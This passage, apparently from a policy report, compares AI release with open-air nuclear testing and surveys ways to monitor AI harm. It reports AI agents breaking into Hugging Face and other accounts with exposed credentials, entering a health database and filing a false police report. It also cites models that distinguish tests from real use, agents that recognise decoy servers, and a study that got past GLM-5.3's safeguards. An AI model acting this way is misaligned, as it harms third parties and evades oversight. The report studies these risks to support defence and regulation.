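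METR does not answer to the companies it inspects, but it depends on them for access, and it acknowledges that several have given it free use of their models. It might soften its criticism to keep that access, though there is little sign of this so far. METR criticized Anthropic's February report in May, and Anthropic gave it access again in August. A harder problem to solve is that a company with something to hide can refuse inspection, so the laboratories that admit inspectors may not be the ones that most need inspecting.

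Permission to measure unreleased models gave METR information that outsiders could not get. Anyone can test public models and plot their scores. Mowshowitz argues that those scores alone could be read as a single jump in 2026 with no lasting change in the rate of progress, and that the unreleased models rule this out. Adding those models raised the estimated speed only from about 1.7 to 1.9, which is small compared with the uncertainty. Outsiders could therefore have reached a similar estimate, but with much less evidence about the cause of that speed or what would come next.

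### Traces outside the laboratory

Hacking is the harm from internal use most likely to leave a trace that outsiders can find. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and recorded more than 17,000 of the attackers' actions, enough to reconstruct what had happened. Strontium-90 in a child's tooth pointed to nuclear fission, but Hugging Face could not tell from its records whose model was responsible, or whether the agents ran on a hosted model or an open-weight one. OpenAI publicly identified the models as its own on 21 July, five days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack.

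Outsiders may never learn of smaller intrusions without the developer's help. OpenAI's later review found that its models had also used exposed passwords or similar credentials to enter four accounts on other services during the attack, and a few more during other tests. The company said it was notifying the services' owners. If it had not searched its own records, some of those owners might not have learned that an AI model had entered the account, or which company's model it was.

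Other harms would be harder for outsiders to detect. A thief who copied a model's parameters would leave the originals in place, so the only evidence might be in the developer's network logs until someone used the copy. If an employee misused an unreleased model, the victim might see the damage, but only the company would have a record of the requests. A model that helps train its successor could pass on a flaw, and outsiders who later found the flaw in a released model could not trace it back to the earlier one. Faster research would show up in the next public model's scores, but by then the laboratory might already be using a stronger model. Confidential summaries of the risks from internal use may help California notice such problems earlier, but the state relies on the companies to write them.

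## Is releasing a frontier model like testing a bomb in the open air?

Publishing an open-weight model is more like an open-air nuclear test than offering a hosted model is, mainly because nobody can undo the release. Fallout was an unwanted by-product of testing, so the weapons laboratories could move their tests underground and keep most of what they valued. With either kind of AI release, however, people want access to the model, and both the benefits and most of the harm come from that access. A developer can block some harmful uses, but it cannot end the public's exposure to the model without also losing some of the benefits.

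### The comparison by feature

| Feature | Open-air nuclear test | Hosted release | Open-weight release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Developing weapons | Offering a service | Letting others run and adapt a model |
| Who benefits | The testing state and its allies | Users and the developer | Anyone able to run the model |
| Who is exposed | Nearly everyone, children most | Users and the people they target | The same, with fewer safeguards |
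| Consent | None | Users agree to terms, others do not | The same |
| Spread across borders | Wind carries it | A developer or state can block a country | Copies travel freely |
| Reversibility | None, though the fallout decays | The developer can withdraw the model within hours | None, though the model becomes outdated |
| Marker | Strontium-90 | The developer's logs, and sometimes a public post | Usually none |
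| Dose and harm | Scientists usually assume proportion | No common unit | No common unit |
| Number of actors | Three main states in 1963 | A few leading companies | Many developers in several countries |
| Substitutes | Underground tests | Limited access, stronger filters | Hosted access, staged release |
| Verifying a limit | Easy from abroad | Easy for public release, hard for use | Easy for publication, hard for use |

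A developer can withdraw a hosted model if releasing it proves to be a mistake, which is a clear advantage over both a bomb test and an open-weight release. Anthropic switched off Fable 5 on the evening it received the government's order. Withdrawal does not repair the damage already done, since sexual images may stay online and thieves still have the passwords they stole, but it stops the developer from adding to that damage.

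### Four premises

The argument that fallout offers a precedent for AI has four premises:

1. Release puts risk on people who did not agree to it.
2. The harm builds up and spreads over many people.
3. Outsiders can measure it.
4. Measurement can lead to restraint.

If all four hold, independent measurement of the harm from released models could help bring about limits on release.

Releasing a frontier model does put risk on people who never agreed to it. The women in photos that Grok altered to undress them had not accepted its terms of use, and neither has a hospital that someone attacks with an AI model. Users are a harder case, because they choose to open the app but cannot judge a risk that the company itself can barely estimate. Still, governments allow many activities that endanger bystanders. Drivers put pedestrians at risk, for example, and governments require licences and insurance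 and set speed limits instead of banning cars. Lack of consent is a good reason to regulate AI and compensate its victims. It was a stronger reason to stop open-air nuclear tests, because people could hardly avoid fallout in milk, rain and air, and those outside the testing countries often got nothing in return.

The second premise fits AI less well. Strontium-90 from each test added to what was already in the soil, and scientists could estimate deaths from everyone's combined dose. AI harms such as delusions, sexual images and hacked databases have no common unit. Some do build up, because images remain online and copies of models multiply. But the known harm often falls heavily on a few people, so individual cases are easier to see than a cancer from fallout, while the total is harder to express. A very large cyberattack could also do more harm than all the smaller incidents before it,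 and the average harm from those incidents would not predict it.

The third premise is only partly true. With either form of release, outsiders can measure a model's capabilities much better than they can measure how people use it. In October 2026 the security firm Irregular reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, had completed three of 13 simulated multi-stage cyberattacks at least once. That was the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). Other laboratories can download the same model and test it themselves, but they can't find out how many criminals have downloaded it.

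Measurement has sometimes led to restraint, but usually when those involved had to give up little. Fallout data contributed to a treaty that still allowed underground tests, and X had to block only one kind of request. A general limit on releasing capable models would require developers to give up far more, and many more parties would have to agree to it. In 1963, three governments could end nearly all new fallout. *Red Lines* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security, counts at least seven developers of capable open-weight systems in China alone.

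Outside measurement can therefore probably lead to restrictions on particular harmful uses, especially of hosted models, but it is much less likely to stop release altogether.

### Users, misusers and gradual deployment

Defenders of release can point out that hundreds of millions of people choose to use these models, whereas nobody wanted fallout. Some customers may even feel harmed by slower progress. The Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) describes an antitrust suit that accuses the four companies of coordinating a slowdown at the expense of paying subscribers. The allegation is unproven.

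These benefits are a strong argument against banning release but a much weaker one against a narrow rule, because few people lose anything of value when a company blocks sexual images of real people made without their consent. The benefits also go mostly to users, while many of the victims are not users.

Another objection is that a model usually causes harm only when a person misuses it, whereas fallout harmed people without anyone else's help. On this view, the law should punish the person who makes the image or breaks into the computer. But that person may be anonymous or abroad, and it is often easier to change one model than to catch thousands of its users. Some harms also involve no human misuse, as when a chatbot encourages a user's delusions or when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

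The most practical argument for release is that it reveals flaws. Amazon's researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards within days of its launch, and Anthropic then trained a filter against the technique. A developer that kept its models private for years and then released a far stronger one would expose the public to all of that model's undiscovered flaws at once. A developer can instead deploy a model gradually, giving it to a few users and fixing what goes wrong before admitting more. Weapons designers also learned from each explosion, but they could not use what they learned to remove its fallout.

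Gradual deployment works only if flaws show up while the harm is still small and the developer then acts on them. X offered one-click image editing to all its users at once and restricted the feature only after people had made millions of images. Gradual deployment also exposes early users to some of the harm that reveals the flaws, which brings back the problem of consent.

For open weights, the gradual steps have to come before publication. Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) proposes that a developer first offer monitored access through its own servers, let customers adapt the model there, and work with vetted defenders, widening access only when the evidence supports it. The company publishes open-weight models, so it has an interest in showing that a safe path exists, but it admits that it has not worked out the whole path. Z.ai followed a short version of this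 approach with GLM-5.3. It withheld the weights for two weeks while vetted security partners evaluated the model, according to the newsletter article *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Two weeks is enough to run many tests, but organizations often need longer to repair their software.

### Marginal risk

Developers often defend an open-weight release by arguing that people could already do the same things with other tools. The relevant quantity is marginal risk, which *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines as the extent to which a release increases the risk to society beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose. In symbols,

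marginal risk = risk with the release − risk without it

If criminals would carry out 100 serious cyberattacks a year with existing tools and 103 after a new release, the marginal risk is three attacks a year, even if they used the new model in 50 of them. Marginal risk is the right measure for judging a single release, because withholding the model would prevent only those three attacks.

Nobody can observe what would happen without the release, so developers who estimate its effect compare the new model with older ones. Thinking Machines Lab did this for its Inkling and Inkling-Small models. It ran internal tests, gave four outside organizations early access to Inkling, and trained both models further to bring out the most harmful things they could do. It concluded that releasing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond what other open-weight models already posed. However, *Frontier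 Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) finds that most current evaluations do not systematically compare models with existing tools.

The answer also depends on which tools the developer compares the model with. GLM-5.3 looks much less novel beside the best hosted models than beside the tools a criminal could actually use. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, a study for Anthropic, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get around its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The same techniques failed against Anthropic's own safeguarded models. An open model can therefore add to the danger even when a hosted model is equally capable, because the hosted model refuses to help an attacker. Anthropic sells a competing product, but outsiders can download GLM-5.3 and check the finding about it.

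Several groups have measured how long it takes open-weight models to catch up in hacking skills:

- AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, puts the delay at 4 to 7 months for models tested in mid-2026. For open models released between January and September 2025, it was 6 to 10 months.
- CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found that GLM-5.2, released in June, had similar hacking skills to a closed model from February.
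- Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, found that the newer GLM-5.3 scored where the best closed models had stood 6 to 7 months earlier.

The three groups used different tests, and two of them examined an older model, so these results do not show that the gap is still shrinking. AISI also warned that its result could not be used to predict whether open models would match the large jump that closed models made in April 2026. That jump included Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which Fasano and colleagues describe as the first model that could build sophisticated attacks on software from start to finish by itself. They say that GLM-5.3 had a similar ability only five months later, though Barry's estimate suggests that it had not fully caught up.

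Delaying a general release gives defenders time to fix their software. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected defenders first, and they used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. The marginal risk of a release therefore depends on when it happens, and a model that would be dangerous to release today may add little risk once defenders have fixed those vulnerabilities.

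Cost matters as well as skill. AISI estimated that one long simulated attack cost about $85 with either of two hosted Anthropic models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model. The cheapest model didn't get as far in the attack, but an attacker could run it about 70 times for the price of one attempt with a hosted model.

Evidence of harm from open weights is clearest for images. In a November update, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) states that modified open-weight image generators had become the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material. That ranking is uncertain, but few people doubt that these models have added to the harm. The evidence is thinner for other dangers, and *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) says it is unclear how much risk open-weight models will add compared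 with closed ones.

### Small additions that cannot be undone

Judging each release against the previous ones has a serious weakness, because every release becomes part of the baseline for the next. Suppose that each of ten releases raises the number of attacks by 3%. The total after the tenth is

100 × 1.03¹⁰ ≈ 134

No single release added more than four attacks, so each developer could truthfully call its contribution small, yet attacks rose by a third. *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the same warning without the calculation. Fallout posed the same problem, because governments could describe almost any single test as a trivial addition to natural radiation. A limit on the total would address this better than a limit on each release, but nobody yet knows how to measure the total for AI.

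A test at release may also miss what happens later. Users can fine-tune an open-weight model to remove its safeguards, or combine it with tools that did not exist when the developer tested it. If the result is dangerous, the developer cannot correct it. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still help, but only at certain chokepoints, because developers lose control of the weights once they publish them.

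The same permanence is useful to honest users. AISI notes that people can run open-weight models without sending data to the developer, and can rely on a model that no company can change or withdraw. Researchers need the weights for some kinds of safety work. Hugging Face relied on an open-weight model to analyse the attack by OpenAI's agents. A rule based only on the worst uses of open weights would not account for these benefits.

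Irreversibility is still a reason to demand stronger evidence before publishing weights than before offering a hosted model. A developer that delays can still publish the weights later, but cannot recall them once they are published.

### Scholars on the nuclear comparison

Most scholars who compare AI with nuclear technology write about weapons and power stations rather than fallout. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons from nuclear history for AI. They cover the early years of the technology, rivalry between states, international institutions, and domestic safety rules. Hatz does not discuss fallout in her summary.

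The works usually justify comparing AI with nuclear technology by noting that both can do great good and great harm, grew out of scientific breakthroughs and matter to national power. They also list differences: AI is software, it changes faster, private companies lead its development, and governments disagree about how dangerous it is. Hatz argues that the comparison can still be useful because it supplies concepts such as deterrence, makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss, and helps identify policies that may fail. Her example is the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy, which the Soviet Union rejected as an attempt to preserve American dominance. A proposal that locks in one country's lead in AI might fail for the same reason.

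Hatz's defence makes the analogy hard to refute because it treats differences between the two cases as lessons rather than as evidence against the analogy. The comparison is more useful when it leads to a claim that could be wrong. For example, the fallout case suggests that measurement leads to limits mainly where there is a substitute for the restricted activity, which later AI rules could contradict.

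According to one of the works Hatz reviews, releasing a trained model has no direct nuclear parallel, a difference that is particularly important for open weights. A country that obtained a bomb design still needed uranium or plutonium for each bomb, but anyone with a copy of a model can make another for almost nothing. If a model were dangerous, publishing it would be closer to handing out weapons than to testing one, and the comparison with fallout would understate the danger.

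In *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, Röhrlich notes that AI has had no equivalent of Hiroshima to demonstrate its worst danger. But she also argues that nuclear technology did not come with a clear line between peaceful and dangerous uses. Governments disputed that line for decades and adopted the rules they could agree on, which were not always the most reliable. The line between a model that is safe to release and one that is not will probably come about in much the same way.

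### Verifying a limit

A ban on releasing certain models to the public would be fairly easy to verify, because a company cannot offer a model to everyone and keep it secret. Like the 1963 treaty, the ban would not cover the activity that is hardest to detect, which for AI is training and using models in private.

Daley imagines an agreement in which the United States and China declare every training run above a certain amount of computing and let each other monitor it. Inspectors would need to know how many chips a data centre has and how they are being used, but the same information would reveal how a country's best laboratory works and how quickly the country could expand. In nuclear arms control, too, evidence of compliance was often hard to separate from military secrets.

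Better tools may not solve this problem. An AI system that can spot a forbidden training run in a data centre's records can also infer other secrets from them. Daley expects the inspected country to share less in response, which would leave more doubt about whether it was complying. Opponents of the agreement could then use that doubt to demand more intrusive inspections, which would again increase the fear of spying.

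Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) is more hopeful. About 300 sensor stations now monitor nuclear test bans, with no known major failure, and the strongest nuclear inspection systems all grew out of weaker ones. Baker concludes that AI agreements could become about as easy to verify as nuclear ones if engineers found secure ways to check chips without exposing the data on them. But three years later, Daley still calls it conjecture that such methods would hold up against a hostile state.

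### The campaigns for a halt

The main American proposals of 2026 for stopping AI development rest more on warnings of future harm than on counts of present harm. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which has not become law. The act would pause advanced AI development and outlaw superintelligent systems, as well as systems with certain traits that lead towards superintelligence, according to a November article in *Reason*. It mainly targets AI that would far surpass people, and nobody can yet measure the harm from such AI.

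On 12 November four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in San Francisco, asking a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) opens with recent incidents, but much of its argument that AI could cause a catastrophe comes from the companies' own leaders. It cites an estimate by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, of about a 25% chance that the future of AI goes "really, really badly", and Anthropic's warning to investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic incident.

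These statements deserve some weight, because the people making them have seen models that the public has not. But they are judgements rather than measurements, even when a plaintiff quotes them. Executives may exaggerate the power of what they sell, and companies list remote dangers in securities filings partly to protect themselves from lawsuits.

Counts of present harm do not measure the risk from later models. The number of sexual images that Grok made is no guide to whether a later model will escape human control, just as the amount of strontium-90 in milk was no guide to the chance of nuclear war. The 1963 treaty removed most of the fallout but left the weapons in place. Campaigners who win support by documenting harm from images and chatbots may likewise get rules that cover only those harms.

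### Near misses and capability tests

Near misses are more relevant to a future catastrophe because they show safeguards failing. The nonprofits' complaint lists several from 2026, in which AI agents tried to hack a university library in New Mexico, entered an Australian government health database without permission, and sent a false report to the police in Philadelphia. According to the complaint, companies were reportedly investigating thousands of similar events, which would mean that loss of control on a small scale is already common.

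The step from small events to a catastrophe is much harder to estimate. Suppose that 3,000 such events have occurred and none became a catastrophe. A standard statistical rule puts the upper limit on the chance per event, with 95% confidence, at roughly

3 ÷ 3,000 = 0.1%

With another 10,000 events, that limit would allow for as many as ten catastrophes, or none. Thousands of harmless near misses therefore cannot show whether the danger is negligible or large. The calculation also assumes that future events will resemble past ones, which is doubtful when the models keep getting stronger. Near misses are most useful for finding out which safeguard failed, so that a developer can repair it.

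Researchers can also commit to specific predictions. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* makes nine about how a first major terrorist attack using AI might happen. Because these are falsifiable, they are better than a vague warning, but predictions about how an attack will unfold are hard to check before one happens. Predictions about earlier signs, such as the first open-weight model to complete a given simulated attack, would be more useful to a government that wants to act in time.

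Capability tests can provide such signs. They show what a model could do before anyone has used it for harm, and outsiders can repeat them on open-weight models. But AISI's simulated networks have no active defenders, so a model that succeeds there might fail against a well-guarded company. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* warns that tests could also understate the danger, since frontier models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and may behave differently in each.

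A capability test can still justify restraint without proving that a catastrophe is likely. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview because of what the model could do, not because criminals had already used it. The vulnerabilities that defenders then found showed the ability was real. That evidence was enough to justify delaying one release by a few months. A permanent halt to all development would sacrifice far more, and a test of one model's hacking skills is weak evidence of whether a future system would escape control.

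## What an independent monitor of AI harm would need

Outsiders could measure the harm from current models much better than they do now, though nobody can yet measure the danger from future ones. The cases so far suggest seven requirements.

| Requirement | A case that met it | A case that did not |
|---|---|---|
| A marker or comparison that ties the harm to its cause | Images that Grok's own account posted | Suicidal thoughts among ChatGPT users |
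| A sample that the developer did not choose | Milk that Consumers Union bought in 50 cities | OpenAI's figures on users in distress |
| A denominator | The 720 members of the European Parliament | AI incident databases |
| A baseline from before the exposure | Baby teeth that formed before the first hydrogen bombs | The mental health of chatbot users before they had chatbots |
| Stored records that others can reopen | The St. Louis teeth, still usable after half a century | Fallout records that France kept closed until 2013 |
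| Secure funding | New Zealand's government radiation laboratory | The St. Louis collection, which ended with its grants |
| Results that the public can understand | Strontium-90 in milk | The limit of 100 counts a minute for tuna |

A monitor most needs the marker or comparison, because without one it can show that people are suffering but not that AI is the cause. A missing baseline is the hardest gap to fill later. Kalckar saw in 1958 that families would soon throw away the oldest teeth, and a monitor of AI likewise has to start before a product reaches most of its users.

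### Decoy servers and the PHP flaws

A decoy server, or honeypot, is a computer that looks ordinary but has no real users, so almost anyone who tries to break into it is an attacker or a researcher. The monitor owns the machine, so it can record what happens there without a developer's permission.

An emergency in October 2026 showed how much the type of decoy matters. Researchers using AI had found two flaws in PHP, a programming language used by a large share of the world's websites. Together, the flaws, known as PHP2Shell, could let a stranger run commands on a web server. News of them leaked before the fix was ready on 21 October. Constantin (2026), in *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says*, reported on 22 October that the internet company Cloudflare had counted millions of attempts to exploit the flaws, while German, Dutch and Japanese officials knew of none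 that had worked.

Some decoys can record only attempted attacks. OffSeq's *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026) describes a suspicious request that reached the security firm's decoys about 16 hours before the patch was released, which is useful evidence of how early attackers knew about the flaw. But the decoys only imitate a PHP server, so no attack on them could succeed.

The security company GreyNoise also ran servers that really had the flaws. Its *PHP2SHELL Activity 2026* (2026) lists 209,276 attempts by 28 October, of which two succeeded, or about one in 105,000. But the attempts came from only 414 internet addresses, and both successes came from the same one. The rate per address, one in 414, is more meaningful because a single program can send thousands of useless requests.

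The security researcher James Pavur tried a public version. He put the key to $500 in bitcoin on a rented server that cost $2.50 a month and invited anyone to steal it. Tens of thousands of people tried, and one succeeded. *Observations from Running stealmybitcoin.com* (Pavur 2026) concludes that the flaw was real but that relatively unskilled attackers with AI could not yet exploit flaws of this kind. The second conclusion is less certain because his visitors came mostly from a technology news site, he did not know how skilled they were or which of them used AI, and his full request logs covered only about 600 of the challenge's 1,600 minutes. A skilled criminal would also have had little reason to reveal a working attack for $500.

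Attacks on real targets went further than the decoys suggested. On the day GreyNoise recorded its first success, Corvin (2026) reported in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* that attackers had used the flaws to compromise 24 firewalls after hitting targets in four countries. Decoys mainly catch attackers who go after everything they can find, and can miss those who pick valuable victims. In December, Irei (2026) was still asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the alarm had been justified.

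None of these counts shows how many of the attackers used AI. To measure that, a decoy needs a marker that helps identify AI agents. *LLM Agent Honeypot* (2024) describes decoys with hidden instructions that a language model might obey but an ordinary attack program would not. The researchers also timed the responses. In about three months they recorded 8,130,731 attempts and found eight possible AI agents, or about one per million attempts. Anyone who runs the same decoys today can use that figure as a baseline.

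A rising count of AI attacks on decoys would be good evidence that AI attacks had increased, but a falling count would be ambiguous because agents that recognize decoys can skip them. *Say Shibboleth* (2026), a study of how to identify the model behind an attack, cites a hacking agent that recognized open-source decoys in 97% of cases when its instructions described the clues and in 19% when they didn't. Fallout monitoring didn't have this problem, because where fallout landed didn't depend on where people measured it.

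### Excess words

Research on scientific writing offers a method that has both a marker of AI use and a baseline. The marker is a set of words that language models overuse, and a sudden rise in those words after 2022 indicates how much text AI has altered. *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak, 2026) applies this method to 1.2 million papers. To get the baseline, the researchers fitted a straight line to each word's frequency from 2018 to 2022 and extended it to estimate how often people would have used the word without AI.

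By that projection, 33% of abstracts in December 2025 should have contained the word "these", but 50% did. The gap of 17 points understates the use of AI, since some of the abstracts that AI edited would have contained the word anyway. Even if every AI-edited abstract contained "these", the share of edited abstracts would have to be at least

(0.50 − 0.33) ÷ (1 − 0.33) ≈ 25%

Holzwarth and colleagues get a much higher figure when they use many of their 379 marker words together. They estimate that 89% of full papers showed signs of AI in December 2025. When they tested the method on simulated data, it came within two percentage points of the known answer.

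Words that AI does not favour can serve as a control. *Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing* (2025) counted abstracts containing such words and found 89,617 in 2024, within 3% of the 87,318 that the earlier trend predicted. The general style of abstracts had therefore not changed enough to explain the jump in the marker words.

The baseline becomes less reliable every year. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) notes that some of the best-known marker words became much rarer once people learned to associate them with AI, while others have entered human speech. A monitor needs to update its word list, but no large body of new writing is now certain to be free of AI influence.

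The method also measures exposure, not harm. The 89% includes papers in which AI polished a few sentences. The estimate for 2025 ranges from 28% in Britain to 85% in South Korea, where researchers may benefit from help with English. To measure a harm, a monitor could check a random sample of papers for invented references, which Holzwarth and colleagues name as one of the dangers.

### Donated conversations

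Users can obtain their own chatbot histories and share them. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) collected histories from 300 people who used their right of access under European privacy law. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) drew on 202,590 conversations from 1,252 people in India, Pakistan, Brazil and Nigeria. A full history is much better evidence than a few alarming screenshots because it also contains the conversations in which nothing went wrong.

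The weakness of donated chats is that users choose whether to donate them. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) compared Character.AI users who donated their chats with those who declined. People with higher well-being were less likely to donate, which would make the chatbot look more harmful than it is. The most intensive users were also less likely to donate, which could hide harm. The study corrected for these differences statistically, which was possible only because it had surveyed both groups.

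*AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026) found almost no such difference. The median donor had 0.252 ChatGPT conversations a day and the median non-donor had 0.259. But all 767 people compared belonged to a group that had already shared ChatGPT data with researchers, so the result is weak evidence about people who would never share any. A monitor should invite people at random and record what it can about those who refuse.

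### Repeated tests of released models

Outsiders can send a model the same requests every month and use the results as a baseline for later versions. AI Forensics did something similar when it measured Grok's images again after X introduced restrictions. Testers need to record the date and model version, and to keep some requests secret so that developers cannot train a model to pass. They should also include harmless requests, because a company can improve its safety score by making its model refuse too much.

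Such tests cannot show how often users raise these subjects, but donated conversations can. Suppose that one conversation in 1,000 mentions suicide, and that a model gives a dangerous reply in 2% of tests modelled on those conversations. The rate of dangerous replies is then

0.001 × 0.02 = 1 in 50,000 conversations

Neither method could produce this number alone. It is still a rate of exposure, not of harm.

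### The missing white-collar jobs

Some harms leave no marker, so a monitor can only compare what happened with the earlier trend. In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute, an American labour research group, and the organization RAISE US published such a comparison in *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges*. Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, report that the United States had about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than the 33.4 million expected if such jobs had kept growing as they did from 2005 to 2019. Employers had mostly stopped hiring people rather than dismissed them.

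The size of the gap depends heavily on the trend. Earlier in the year Burning Glass's chief economist had arrived at twice the number. Levanon (2026), in *Three Million Missing Jobs*, extended the growth of 2015 to 2019, which was 1.9% a year. His group of industries was also somewhat larger, so the choice of years does not explain the whole difference, but it can explain a lot. These industries had about 33 million jobs at the end of 2019. If their normal growth were 1.4% a year instead of 1.9%, then after six years the number of missing jobs would fall by

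33 million × (1.019⁶ − 1.014⁶) ≈ 1.1 million

Even an accurate measurement of the gap would not identify its cause. The November report cautions that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may have contributed. Levanon argues that the end of the boom does not explain the gap in his own estimate, because white-collar employment had only just returned to its old trend by late 2022 and the gap has kept widening since. But Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026) dates the peak in these jobs to November 2022, the month in which OpenAI released ChatGPT. Hardly any company could have replaced staff with it that soon, so at least the start of the decline must have had another cause.

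Axios' *White-collar jobs are under pressure, but the labor market is fine* (2026) also mentions that some companies may be cutting costs because of what they expect AI to do. Any resulting job losses would be a result of AI even if the software never did the work.

A comparison group helps, but it may not isolate the effect of AI. Meng and Chen (2026), in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, measured how employment in industries that AI could affect had changed relative to other industries, and compared the result for young and older workers. By late 2025 young workers had fallen behind older ones by about 16% on this measure. The same calculation gives 15% for the recession of 2001 and its aftermath, and 18% for that of 2008–09, both long before generative AI. Older workers in the exposed industries also lost ground in those earlier recessions, but this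 time they did not. AI may therefore be responsible for the recent decline, but the pattern does not prove it.

Studies that find no effect are just as inconclusive. American workers report that AI saves them 1.4% to 2.2% of their working hours. If employers had turned all of that time into job cuts, total employment of 159 million would be lower by

159 million × 0.014 to 0.022 ≈ 2.2 to 3.5 million jobs

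In *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?*, Meng and Chen (2026) re-examined two employment comparisons and found that neither could exclude even this extreme case. AI could therefore account for a gap of 1.5 million without existing studies detecting it. Better evidence would have to come from employers' records of how many hours each occupation uses AI, linked to later hiring decisions.

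### Permission to test and access to data

Decoys, word counts and donations partly avoid the need for a company's consent, but repeated tests often require it. A researcher who tries to make a hosted model misbehave may break the company's terms of use, and the company can close the account or sue. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, proposed that developers promise not to take legal action against testers who act in good faith and follow agreed rules. It also proposed a standard form for reporting flaws and a shared system for sending reports to every affected company, because a trick that defeats one model's safeguards often works on others.

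Software companies have long made similar promises to people who look for security flaws, so the proposal is practical. The main objection is that an abuser could claim to be a tester. Clear rules about what testers may do, and a duty to report what they find, would make that claim easier to reject. A more serious weakness is that a company can withdraw a voluntary promise when the results become embarrassing, so a law would be safer for researchers. Protection from lawsuits helps people find flaws, but it gives them no information about how many users the flaws affect.

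European law goes further by giving some researchers a right to companies' internal data. Researchers can apply to study risks to society from very large platforms and search engines, and once a national regulator has vetted them, the company must share the data (European Commission, 2025, *Commission adopts delegated act on data access under the Digital Services Act*). The process opened in October 2025, but by May 2026 researchers had filed almost 50 requests and none had yet obtained any data (Brandstätter, 2026, *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review*).

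The right may soon apply to chatbots. On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine, and OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the extra duties, according to Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* (2026). Researchers could then try to check OpenAI's estimates of users in distress. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, expect that many questions about the designation will be answered only as the Commission supervises the company, and access to private conversations is likely to be among the most disputed. As one solution, OpenAI could run the researchers' program on a random sample of conversations while a regulator's technician watches, and return only the totals.

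The designation applies only to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, so it doesn't cover smaller chatbots or open-weight models that people run on their own computers.

### Scientific panels

Even with better data, people will disagree about what the data mean. In the 1950s governments asked the UN radiation committee to interpret fallout data, and two international efforts now do similar work on AI. The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. Its 40 experts serve in a personal capacity and summarize research on non-military AI. The *International AI Safety Report*, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, draws on about 100 experts and has advisers from some 30 countries.

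The *International AI Safety Report* and the UN panel both review existing studies, and neither can require a company to hand over data. They could still settle some disputes, such as which years make a reasonable baseline for white-collar jobs, or how large a study has to be before a finding of "no effect" is meaningful. The report seems better suited to this, because it concentrates on risks and has published updates between its annual editions. The UN panel has a broader mandate and a better claim to speak for countries without AI companies. But the United States, where most of the leading developers are based, voted against appointing the panel's members.

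A panel can be useful without reaching agreement. When American and British scientists reported on fallout in 1956, their disagreement about strontium-90 and cancer showed the public the limits of the evidence. Publishing only the points they agreed on would have hidden those limits.

### A trial of chatbots and delusions

The requirements are easier to judge in a complete study design, such as the following one for testing whether personal conversations with chatbots cause delusions in young adults. Its numbers are assumptions that a pilot study would have to check.

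**Sample.** A national statistics office draws people aged 18 to 35 at random from the population register and asks whether they talk to a chatbot every week about their feelings, relationships or beliefs. It enrols 30,000 who do. Denmark would suit this because it has such a register and researchers there have already searched psychiatric records for mentions of chatbots. The register also has data on people who refuse, so the researchers can see how they differ from those who enrol.

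**Comparison group.** A computer randomly assigns half of the participants to stop such conversations for six months, though they may still use chatbots for work. The other half carry on as before. Everyone receives the same payment. Random assignment makes up for the missing baseline, because the two groups should differ at the start only by chance. Asking people to stop is easier to defend than asking them to start. Some may rely on a chatbot for support, so the trial would need to offer them human help and have an independent board that could halt it.

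Participants answer a questionnaire at the start and end of the study. Clinicians who do not know which group a person is in then interview everyone whose answers suggest a new delusion. Researchers use hospital records to check on participants who drop out.

**Detectable effect.** Suppose that 2% of those who carry on develop a new delusion, some of them for reasons unrelated to AI. With 15,000 people in each group, the smallest difference that the trial would have an 80% chance of detecting is about

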